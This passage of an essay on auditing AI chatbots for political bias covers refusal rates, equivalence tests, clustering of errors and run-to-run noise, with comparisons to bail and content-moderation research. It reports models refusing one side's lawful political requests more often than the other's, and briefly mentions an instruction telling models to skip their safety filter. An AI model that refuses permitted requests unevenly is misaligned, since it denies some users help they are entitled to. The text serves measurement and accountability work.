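The gap is 10 points among people who would commit misconduct and 5 points among people who would not. A quarter of all defendants are in the first category, so the average gap is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 5 = 6.25 points. The remaining 2.75 points of the original 9-point gap come from the difference in risk between the groups.

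The fourth row is the hard part. If a randomly assigned judge released nearly everyone, we could measure each group's average risk, because hardly any outcomes would be missing. New York had no such judge, so Arnold and colleagues extrapolated from the most lenient ones. For example, if 15 per cent of white defendants commit misconduct under judges who release 80 per cent of them, and 17.5 per cent do under judges who release 90 per cent, a straight line gives 20 per cent for a judge who releases everyone.

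By their most conservative estimate, 4.2 of the 6.8 points (62 per cent) remained after allowing for risk. Also adjusting for criminal history and type of crime would have reduced the figure to 3.5 points, because judges' use of these characteristics accounts for part of the unequal treatment. The method requires assignment to be effectively random, the extrapolation to be right, and pretrial misconduct to be the only legitimate ground for detention. It can be used even if judges disagree about who is dangerous. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, by the same researchers, adapts it to algorithms that make bail recommendations.

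### Neutral rules and unequal suspensions

The question of merit has been especially contentious on social media, where conservatives have long accused platforms of censoring them. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study of 9,000 Twitter users who posted about the 2020 US election. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6 per cent of those who had shared a pro-Trump hashtag and 4.5 per cent of those who had shared a pro-Biden one.

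The researchers then compared the news sites each group had linked to before the election. They asked eight professional fact-checkers to rate the trustworthiness of 60 sites. Because fact-checkers might be biased, the researchers also collected ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people. By either set of ratings, the pro-Trump users had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. The pattern held even when only Republicans supplied the ratings, according to MIT Sloan's *Online content moderation*.

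A neutral rule against misinformation could therefore lead to very unequal suspensions. The study doesn't show that Twitter applied a neutral rule, and Mosleh says the analysis doesn't rule out bias. Even if the two sides do behave differently, a platform could still punish one more harshly for the same conduct. A site's quality is also only a rough guide to the accuracy of a particular post.

Two of the researchers addressed this last weakness in a follow-up, *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025). The study used X's Community Notes, in which users propose corrections to individual posts. X publishes a note only if users who normally disagree with each other find it helpful. Republicans wrote 60 per cent of the posts that attracted proposed notes and 70 per cent of those whose notes passed this test, or 2.3 times as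 many as Democrats wrote.

Democrats wrote more of the posts in a random sample, so the gap in notes can't be explained by Republicans posting more. An excess of Democratic note-writers probably doesn't explain it either, because requiring agreement across political lines should then have shrunk the gap, and the gap grew. But the check on posting didn't measure how many people saw each post. If Republicans' false posts reached larger audiences, more of them would attract notes even if both sides wrote the same number of false posts.

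Whether moderation appears politically biased can depend on the standard used. *Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation* (Jiang, Robertson and Wilson, 2020) examined 84,068 comments on 258 political YouTube videos. Comments were more likely to disappear from right-leaning videos, so YouTube failed a test of equal outcomes. But comments on those videos contained more swearing, and the videos drew more dislikes. Once the researchers matched comments on these and other factors, including misinformation and how extreme the video's publisher was, they found no significant difference in how often comments disappeared from left- and right-leaning videos.

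That result depends on whether the factors are legitimate grounds for removal. Swearing in a comment plausibly is a legitimate ground, but the number of dislikes on a video is more doubtful, because political opponents can add them. The study also classified the politics of the video rather than of the commenter, who may have been arguing against the video.

### Rating requests before counting refusals

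Someone auditing an AI model has an advantage over bail researchers, because raters can read a refused request and judge whether it broke a rule, while nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done. With the developer's help, an auditor could also find marginal requests directly by tightening the filter slightly and collecting the requests that switch from answered to refused. If the newly refused Gold requests are less harmful than the newly refused Silver ones, the filter holds Gold to a stricter standard.

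However, raters have to judge whether a request is harmful, whereas a missed court date is a recorded event. The raters should come from both sides of politics, but even mistakes unrelated to party can distort the results. Suppose the chatbot's filter is perfect, but raters mislabel 10 per cent of each party's requests. They will label 740 Gold requests acceptable, including 20 that the filter correctly refused, and 820 Silver requests acceptable, including 10 that it correctly refused. The filter will then appear to refuse 2.7 per cent of Gold's acceptable requests and 1.2 per cent of Silver's.

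Errors of this size are realistic. In *@Grok Is This True?*, human fact-checkers agreed with one another on only 64 per cent of ratings in a sample of 100 posts. Having several people rate each request would reduce the errors, and the auditor could use how often they disagreed to estimate how much of a gap is spurious.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) matched requests by severity before comparing refusals, although they compared Chinese and American models rather than political parties. They selected 58 political requests, such as asking for help manipulating an election, and 58 harmful but non-political requests of similar severity. The Chinese models refused more than the American models, and this gap was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests than for the others.

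This is weak evidence because it comes from only four models per country. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four, about a quarter produce a difference at least as large (p = 0.243). Leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini changes the estimate to −0.9 points.

The same study has better evidence from requests that keep the task the same and change only the place. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse help with lawful, peaceful political activity when it concerned China than when it concerned a foreign democracy or an invented place. This comparison doesn't require a severity score, because the tasks are identical.

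Even a simple swap can change how reasonable a request is. *Poli-Bias* (2026) compares models' answers to paired versions of questions about international conflicts. In 18 per cent of pairs, Qwen3.5-122B fully refused one version but not the other, and in 22 per cent it rejected the premise of only one version. Gemma 4 31B almost never did either. Some of these differences may come from Qwen treating a scenario as implausible rather than favouring one country. People could rate the plausibility of each version to test this, but the study leaves that to future work.

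### Corrections and caveats

If one party's supporters make more false claims, an impartial model will correct them more often. In *@Grok Is This True?*, both Grok and the rival chatbot Perplexity rated posts by Republicans inaccurate more often than posts by Democrats. A quirk of one model is a less likely explanation when two companies' chatbots show the same pattern, but both could share a bias. The posts also weren't a random sample, since users from both parties were more likely to request checks of Republicans' posts. The two chatbots agreed on only 53 per cent of the posts they both rated.

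An auditor can remove the difference in accuracy by giving the model equally false claims about each side. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) did this for four German parties in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, using positions the parties had declared for a voting guide. For example, they asked whether voters resented the far-right AfD's opposition to permanent border controls, though the party supports them. A good answer would correct the mistake. The researchers also asked directly about each position, to separate a model's ignorance from its reluctance to contradict the user.

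When GPT-4o had the knowledge to answer correctly, it corrected false premises most often in questions about the AfD (57 per cent), followed by those about the left-wing party Die Linke (52 per cent). It also tended to reject claims about the AfD when its knowledge was weak, which suggests that the party's name affected its answers. It is hard to say whom this favours, because correcting a false claim about a party can help that party. The researchers didn't analyse questions with true premises, so it is unclear whether the model also wrongly "corrected" true statements about the AfD. GPT-4o is also an old model, so the study's design is more useful than its result.

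Caveats raise a similar problem. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) treats how often a model volunteers opposing arguments as largely a matter of style. Its figures are consistent with that. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored 90 per cent for even-handedness, but GPT-5.5 added opposing arguments to 37 per cent of its answers and Claude to 42 per cent.

If a model adds caveats to one side's essays more often than to the other's, style is a less likely explanation, but the difference may still be justified. For example, one side's essay may need a caveat because it relies on a disputed statistic, while the other side's relies on well-established facts. Auditors could ask a politically balanced group of raters to mark which claims need a caveat before the raters see any of the model's answers. They could then report, for each side, how often the model left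 out a necessary caveat and how often it added an unnecessary one.

### Four standards that can conflict

Once merit differs, people can mean at least four things by equal treatment.

| Standard | What must be equal for both sides | What it can overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Equal outcomes | The share of requests refused | Real differences between the requests |
| Equal thresholds | The level of risk at which refusals begin | Risk estimates that are wrong for one side |
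| Equal accuracy | The rate of mistakes | Whether the rule itself is fair |
| Equal approval | The share of each side's supporters who accept the result | Errors that neither side notices |

If both sides' requests carry the same risks, and the filter estimates those risks equally well, a single threshold satisfies the first three standards. If the risks differ, the standards conflict. The perfect filter for Gold and Silver requests had equal thresholds and equal accuracy but unequal outcomes. Judge Evans had equal thresholds but unequal accuracy, because of the people who would have committed misconduct, she detained 10 of 22 in group 1 and 10 of 30 in group 2.

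Even "equal accuracy" has more than one meaning. Suppose a filter catches 90 per cent of requests that break the rule and wrongly refuses 5 per cent of those that don't, whichever party they come from. It refuses 180 + 40 = 220 Gold requests and 90 + 45 = 135 Silver ones. An innocent request has the same chance of refusal on either side, but 33 per cent of Silver's refusals are mistakes, compared with 18 per cent of Gold's. In general, if v is the share of requests that break the rule, t is the share of those that the filter catches, and f is the share of acceptable requests that it wrongly refuses, then

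share of refusals that are correct = t × v / (t × v + f × (1 − v)).

If the two parties have the same t and f but different v, this share must also differ between them, unless the filter never refuses an acceptable request or never catches a bad one. Researchers can use better data to measure this conflict, but not to remove it.

Equal approval, which Stray and colleagues proposed for answers on controversial questions, can conflict with all the others. In a 2023 survey that MIT Sloan describes, 93 per cent of Democrats and 65 per cent of Republicans wanted platforms to try to reduce harmful misinformation. People who agree that a post is false may therefore still disagree about whether to remove it. *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, a 2023 article, makes the same point.

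There is a reasonable case for each standard. Equal thresholds come closest to even-handedness if that means treating equivalent requests equivalently. Someone who worries about innocent users may care more about wrongful refusals, and someone who distrusts the raters may prefer equal outcomes, which don't depend on anyone's judgement of merit. Equal approval appeals to a company that needs both sides to trust its product. A statistical method can calculate how far meeting one standard would move the model from meeting the others, but choosing between them requires deciding what treatment users are entitled to.

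The rule itself may also favor one side. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the usual goals of AI training, such as avoiding harm, correlate strongly with left-wing principles. If so, a model could apply those goals consistently and still refuse right-wing requests more often.

American discrimination law has faced a similar problem. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), an employer required a high-school diploma for promotion from white and black workers alike. The Supreme Court still found the requirement illegal, because it excluded many more black workers and had little to do with how well people did the job. The ruling concerned race, not politics, but an auditor can similarly ask whether a chatbot's rule has a purpose that justifies its unequal effect. A ban on false polling dates has an obvious purpose whichever party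 it affects more, but a ban on "divisive" language would need a better justification if it mostly stopped one party from making its ordinary arguments.

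## How much evidence a finding of neutrality needs

After Sweden's 2026 election, Chalmers University of Technology announced that the answers of the chatbots it tested "did not benefit any single parliamentary party". The study itself found only that no model was significantly closer to one party than to another, which is a weaker claim. A test may find no significant difference because none exists or because it has too little data to detect one. If a model helps one side more in one out of ten pairs of prompts, a test of 20 pairs will still find no difference in any pair about 12 per cent of the time.

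Researchers who study judges usually try to show a difference, such as a gap between Republican and Democratic appointees, and a small sample makes that harder. But when an auditor treats "no significant bias" as a pass, a small sample makes the model more likely to pass. An auditor who wants to call a model even-handed should therefore have to show that any gap is small.

### Testing whether a gap is small enough

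An equivalence test does this. The auditor first chooses an equivalence margin, Δ, the smallest gap that would matter. The auditor then scores each pair +1 if the right-coded request got the better answer, −1 if the left-coded one did, and 0 if the answers were about equally good. The average of these scores is the gap, g. Its standard error, s, is the typical size of the chance error in g.

The usual method, called two one-sided tests, tries to rule out a gap of Δ or more in each direction. The auditor calculates

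(g + Δ) / s and (Δ − g) / s.

If both numbers are above 1.645, the auditor can conclude that the gap is smaller than Δ, with at most a 5 per cent risk of passing a model whose true gap is Δ or more. This is the same as checking that the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ. The table applies both kinds of test to four made-up audits, with a margin of 3 points.

| Gap | Standard error | Significantly different from zero? | Shown to be under 3 points? |
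|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 4 | No | No |
| 1 point | 1 | No | Yes |
| 1 point | 0.4 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 points | 1 | Yes | No |

The first audit found no significant bias, but only because its sample was too small to detect much. The third found a real bias that is too slight to matter by the auditor's own standard.

A small average gap isn't enough to show neutrality, because a model that favours the left on half the pairs and the right on the other half has a gap of zero. The auditor should also test whether the share of lopsided pairs is below a fixed ceiling.

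### Choosing the margin

Statistics can't determine the margin. The White House budget office's instructions set no pass mark. Anthropic said that scores of 94 to 97 per cent indicated "similar levels of even-handedness", but it didn't say how far apart scores would have to be to count as dissimilar.

One way to choose a margin is to consider the consequences. A gap of 3 points means that, in every 100 pairs, one side gets the better answer three more times than the other. A buyer might accept that for funny stories but not for voting advice. Another is to show supporters of both parties sets of answers with known gaps and find the smallest gap they object to.

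An auditor can create those known gaps deliberately. Kaplan (2026) did something similar for safety tests in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, training two models on medical advice, varying the share that was harmful, and measuring how far their behaviour shifted. A political auditor could instruct a model to favour one party slightly, then more strongly, and measure the gap each instruction produces.

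Kaplan also compares two samples of answers from the same unchanged model. These should show no difference, so any gap between them indicates how much of an apparent gap elsewhere could be noise. But noise doesn't justify a wide margin, since a 10-point gap doesn't become acceptable when an audit is too small to detect it.

### How precise a score of 95 per cent is

Anthropic's test has 1,350 pairs. If they were independent, a score of p from n pairs would have a 95 per cent margin of error of

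1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

which is about 1.2 points for a score of 95 per cent. However, the pairs come from only 150 topics, an average of nine each. A model that writes a lopsided pair of essays about abortion is more likely to write a lopsided pair of stories about it too. If a topic has k pairs, and results within a topic have a correlation of ρ, the margin of error grows by a factor of

√(1 + (k − 1)ρ).

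With nine pairs per topic and an assumed correlation of 0.3, the margin of error grows by a factor of √3.4, or 1.84, to about 2.1 points. The 1,350 pairs then contain about as much information as 400 independent ones, just as three votes on one panel of judges contain less information than three votes in separate cases. Anthropic drew the 150 topics from 60 broader categories. If all pairs within the same category had a correlation of 0.3, the margin of error would be about 3.2 points.

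Auditors should calculate the correlation from their own results, because it varies widely. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, tested Anthropic models on reading exercises in which several questions share a passage. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error on one exercise but raised it by only 10 per cent on another.

Clustering can change the result of an equivalence test. Suppose a model scores 95 per cent because it favours the left in 40 pairs and the right in 28, a gap of 0.9 points.

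| Calculation | 90% interval for the gap | Under 3 points? | Under 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs treated as independent | −1.9 to +0.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Pairs grouped by topic | −2.7 to +1.0 | Yes | No |

With this many pairs, a model whose failures truly favour neither side would pass the test only about 10 per cent of the time with a 2-point margin and about 70 per cent of the time with a 3-point margin. To give such a model an 80 per cent chance of passing, the auditor would need about 400 topics for a 2-point margin and about 180 for a 3-point margin.

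### Why reruns don't add topics

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for analysing such tests, notes that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Averaging several runs reduces this noise, but Miller shows that it leaves the uncertainty from the choice of questions untouched. For paired prompts, with T topics, P pairs per topic and K runs,

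variance of the score = topic variance / T + pair variance / (T × P) + run variance / (T × P × K).

The table assumes that 30 per cent of the variance in a single result comes from differences between topics, 35 per cent from differences between pairs on the same topic, and 35 per cent from chance variation between runs. More runs reduce only the contribution of chance variation.

| Design | Pairs of answers | Margin of error |
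|---|---|---|
| 150 topics, 9 pairs each, 1 run | 1,350 | 2.1 points |
| 150 topics, 9 pairs each, 10 runs | 13,500 | 2.0 points |
| 150 topics, 18 pairs each, 1 run | 2,700 | 2.0 points |
| 300 topics, 9 pairs each, 1 run | 2,700 | 1.5 points |

Doubling the number of topics helps far more than running the whole test ten times, unless the claim is only about these 1,350 pairs. In that case the topics aren't a sample, so only the variance between runs matters, and the margin of error is already about 0.7 points. Most buyers want to know about topics the auditor didn't test, so they need the wider margin. Anthropic warns that its results may vary between runs by somewhat more than its reported confidence intervals.

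Miller advises against removing the noise by turning down a model's temperature (the setting that controls how random its answers are), because this can change the average answer, and users don't normally get the model at that setting.

### Comparing two models pair by pair

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives even-handedness scores of 95 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 per cent for Sonnet 4.6, without margins of error. Suppose two models with those scores failed 68 and 54 of the same 1,350 pairs. An analyst who treats the scores as coming from separate samples gets a difference of 1.0 point with a margin of error of 1.6, which is inconclusive.

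But this loses the advantage of a crossed design. Suppose both models failed the same 48 pairs, only the first failed another 20, and only the second failed another 6. Comparing the models pair by pair cuts the margin of error to about 0.7 points, which makes the difference significant. Grouping by topic would widen both margins.

According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), researchers who compare models in this way and also average repeated answers can detect differences several times smaller. The comparison still measures only how partial the models are relative to each other.

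### Wording, language and answer format

Margins of error cover only what the auditor varied. If every prompt is in English and uses the same template, they don't show how much the results would change with other languages or templates. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured how much such choices matter. They gave eight open-weight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions and scores people from −10 to +10 on an economic and a social scale. For each model and condition, they sampled 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer labels and other features, covering 14 languages.

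Changing the language often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points, and widely used languages such as French and German moved scores about as much as Slovenian or Bulgarian. The order of the answers can matter even more. A model that always picked the first option, regardless of the proposition, would score +4.36 on the social scale and look strongly authoritarian. Debevc and colleagues removed this effect by reversing the order of the options and their labels and averaging the results.

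When the Qwen models reasoned before answering, their scores varied less from prompt to prompt but also moved 0.33 points to the left on the economic scale. The scores with reasoning may therefore be more precise but measure something slightly different from the scores without it. The two modes also used different technical settings, so the reasoning may not explain the whole shift.

In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested four small models with ten wordings of the instructions. The wording significantly affected economic scores, while technical settings such as temperature almost never had a significant effect. They then fine-tuned the models (trained them further for a particular task) on four political and four non-political datasets. Fine-tuning usually shifted the scores, whether or not the data were political.

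Kamal and colleagues ran many separate significance tests, so some individual results may be due to chance. They also found no significant effect of the data's political content and concluded that it made no difference. That is the same mistake as calling a model neutral after finding no significant bias. Only an equivalence test could support their conclusion.

### Near the centre without being centrist

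The larger models in Debevc's study leaned towards the economic left and the libertarian side, while the smallest, Gemma 3 1B, scored close to zero on both scales. Its score was near zero because its answers cancelled out, not because they were moderate. It chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on nearly 80 per cent of the propositions, and its answers pointed in the libertarian-left direction exactly half the time, as random answers would.

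When Debevc and colleagues told the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model to answer as a centrist, its share of strong answers on economic propositions fell from 61 to 21 per cent. Another useful check is to ask a model to adopt opposing political personas. Gemma 3 12B moved from −2.73 on the economic scale to −7.42 as a Marxist and +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire, but the 1B model stayed near the centre whichever persona it was given.

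A weak model could pass a test of paired prompts in a similar way, by writing equally bad essays for both sides. An audit should therefore report how good the answers are as well as how equal they are.

### How long a result stays valid

An auditor can collect thousands of answers from a model in a day, whereas researchers who study courts have few judges and can't repeat a case. But an update to the model can make those answers out of date the next day, while a finding about a retired judge's record stays true.

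Kaplan cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API name. In long conversations, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test. Kamal's results suggest that even an update with no political purpose could change a model's political answers.

A change of settings can have the same effect. Kaplan trained versions of one small model on medical advice that was up to three-quarters harmful. When these versions reasoned first, their answers to safety questions were indistinguishable from those of a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. The experiment didn't cover politics, but companies often turn reasoning off to save money, so auditors should test both settings.

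Auditors should record the model version, test date and settings, and repeat a fixed set of prompts after each update. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Engler and Metaxa, 2026) argues for continuous monitoring. Repeat tests also need an equivalence margin. For example, the federal purchasing agency's clause requires contractors to report changes that "materially" increase bias, so someone has to decide how many points count as material.

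### Many tests and many ways to analyse them

An auditor who tests 150 topics separately at the 5 per cent level should expect seven or eight false alarms from a perfectly even-handed model. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests. Debevc and colleagues tested whether telling a model to skip its "safety filter" helped it play a persona. They examined 48 combinations of model and persona without applying such a correction, and in 33 of them the 95 per cent interval excluded zero. Chance alone would produce two or three such results, so the instruction clearly had some effect, but a few of the 33 are probably false alarms.

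Correction also makes real bias harder to detect, so finding no significant bias after correction is weaker evidence of neutrality than finding none without correction. This is another reason for caution about the Swedish announcement.

The main risk with equivalence tests is a false pass, in which a biased model is found neutral. If a model has to pass on every topic, the auditor doesn't need to correct for running multiple tests, because each additional test makes passing harder. The risk of a false pass rises when an auditor runs several tests and reports only those that the model passed. Nine pairs are far too few to show equivalence on one topic, so testing a handful of broad subjects with many topics in each is more realistic than requiring a pass on every topic.

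Choices about the analysis create the same risk. Two graders, three wordings and two ways of counting refusals give 12 possible results. A developer could publish the most favorable result and a critic the least favorable, both from real data. Adding pairs until the model passes is just as misleading.

The best protection is for auditors to publish their plan before they collect answers. It should state the equivalence margin, the prompts, the number of runs, the grader, the treatment of refusals, the grouping of pairs, and which result is the main one. They can still follow up surprises, as Kaplan did. His preliminary run covered seven kinds of behaviour and showed the clearest shifts in two, so he wrote new questions for those two and reported only the results from the new questions. An auditor who notices a gap on immigration can likewise write new pairs on that topic and retest the model.
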